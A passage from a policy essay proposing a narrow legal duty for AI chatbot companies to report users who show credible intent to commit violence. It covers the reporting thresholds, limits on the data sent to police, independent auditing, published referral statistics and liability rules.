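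Careful plotters can avoid monitoring by running a model on their own computers, so a monitoring system could record everyone except the people it was meant to find. The evidence so far is less discouraging, because Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her, and the Florida analyst disclosed his plan in writing to a company that had said it might report him. As with the sting operations, though, the people who are easiest to catch may not be the most dangerous.

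### Rules for a narrow duty to report

Lawmakers could let companies decide how much to monitor, but regulate what they do once a staff member reads something alarming. A duty could apply when a trained reviewer has reasonable grounds to believe that a user intends to kill or seriously injure people. The reviewer would need something beyond violent language, such as a chosen target, a date, an attempt to get a weapon, or a pattern that grows more specific over weeks. The attack would not have to be imminent, but the reviewer would have to think waiting was dangerous.

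The company would send only the relevant messages and enough context to understand them, including anything that suggested they were fiction or a joke. Police would need a warrant for the rest, except in an emergency. If they found no danger, they and the company would delete the report after a fixed period, apart from what an auditor needed. The user would then learn what had happened, unless telling him would endanger someone or harm an investigation. He could ask an independent body to correct the record.

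An auditor would need access to the company's files, because the figure of 200 referrals could come from a good system or a bad one. Companies should publish how many accounts their software flagged, how many a person read and how many they referred. Police would have to report how many referrals led to a real plan, a weapon or nothing. The auditor should also read a random sample of the cases reviewers dismissed. Attackers are so rare that the sample would probably contain none, but it would show whether reviewers applied the same rule to similar conversations.

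Publishing the rule might help a plotter evade it. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing the legal standard but keeping how their detection software works secret from everyone except the auditor. Some patients still voice threats in therapy, although therapists have worked under a published standard since *Tarasoff*.

Legislators would need to set liability rules as carefully as the reporting threshold. If families can sue over every attack that a company missed, and nobody can sue over a needless police visit, the company's lawyers will advise it to report almost anyone. According to MediaPolicy.ca, critics of Bill C-34 have a similar worry that large fines may push companies to remove too much when policing hate speech. Legislators could protect a company that followed the rule in good faith, whether or not it reported the user, and penalise one that ignored a clear warning or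 repeatedly sent the police to people without reading their messages properly.
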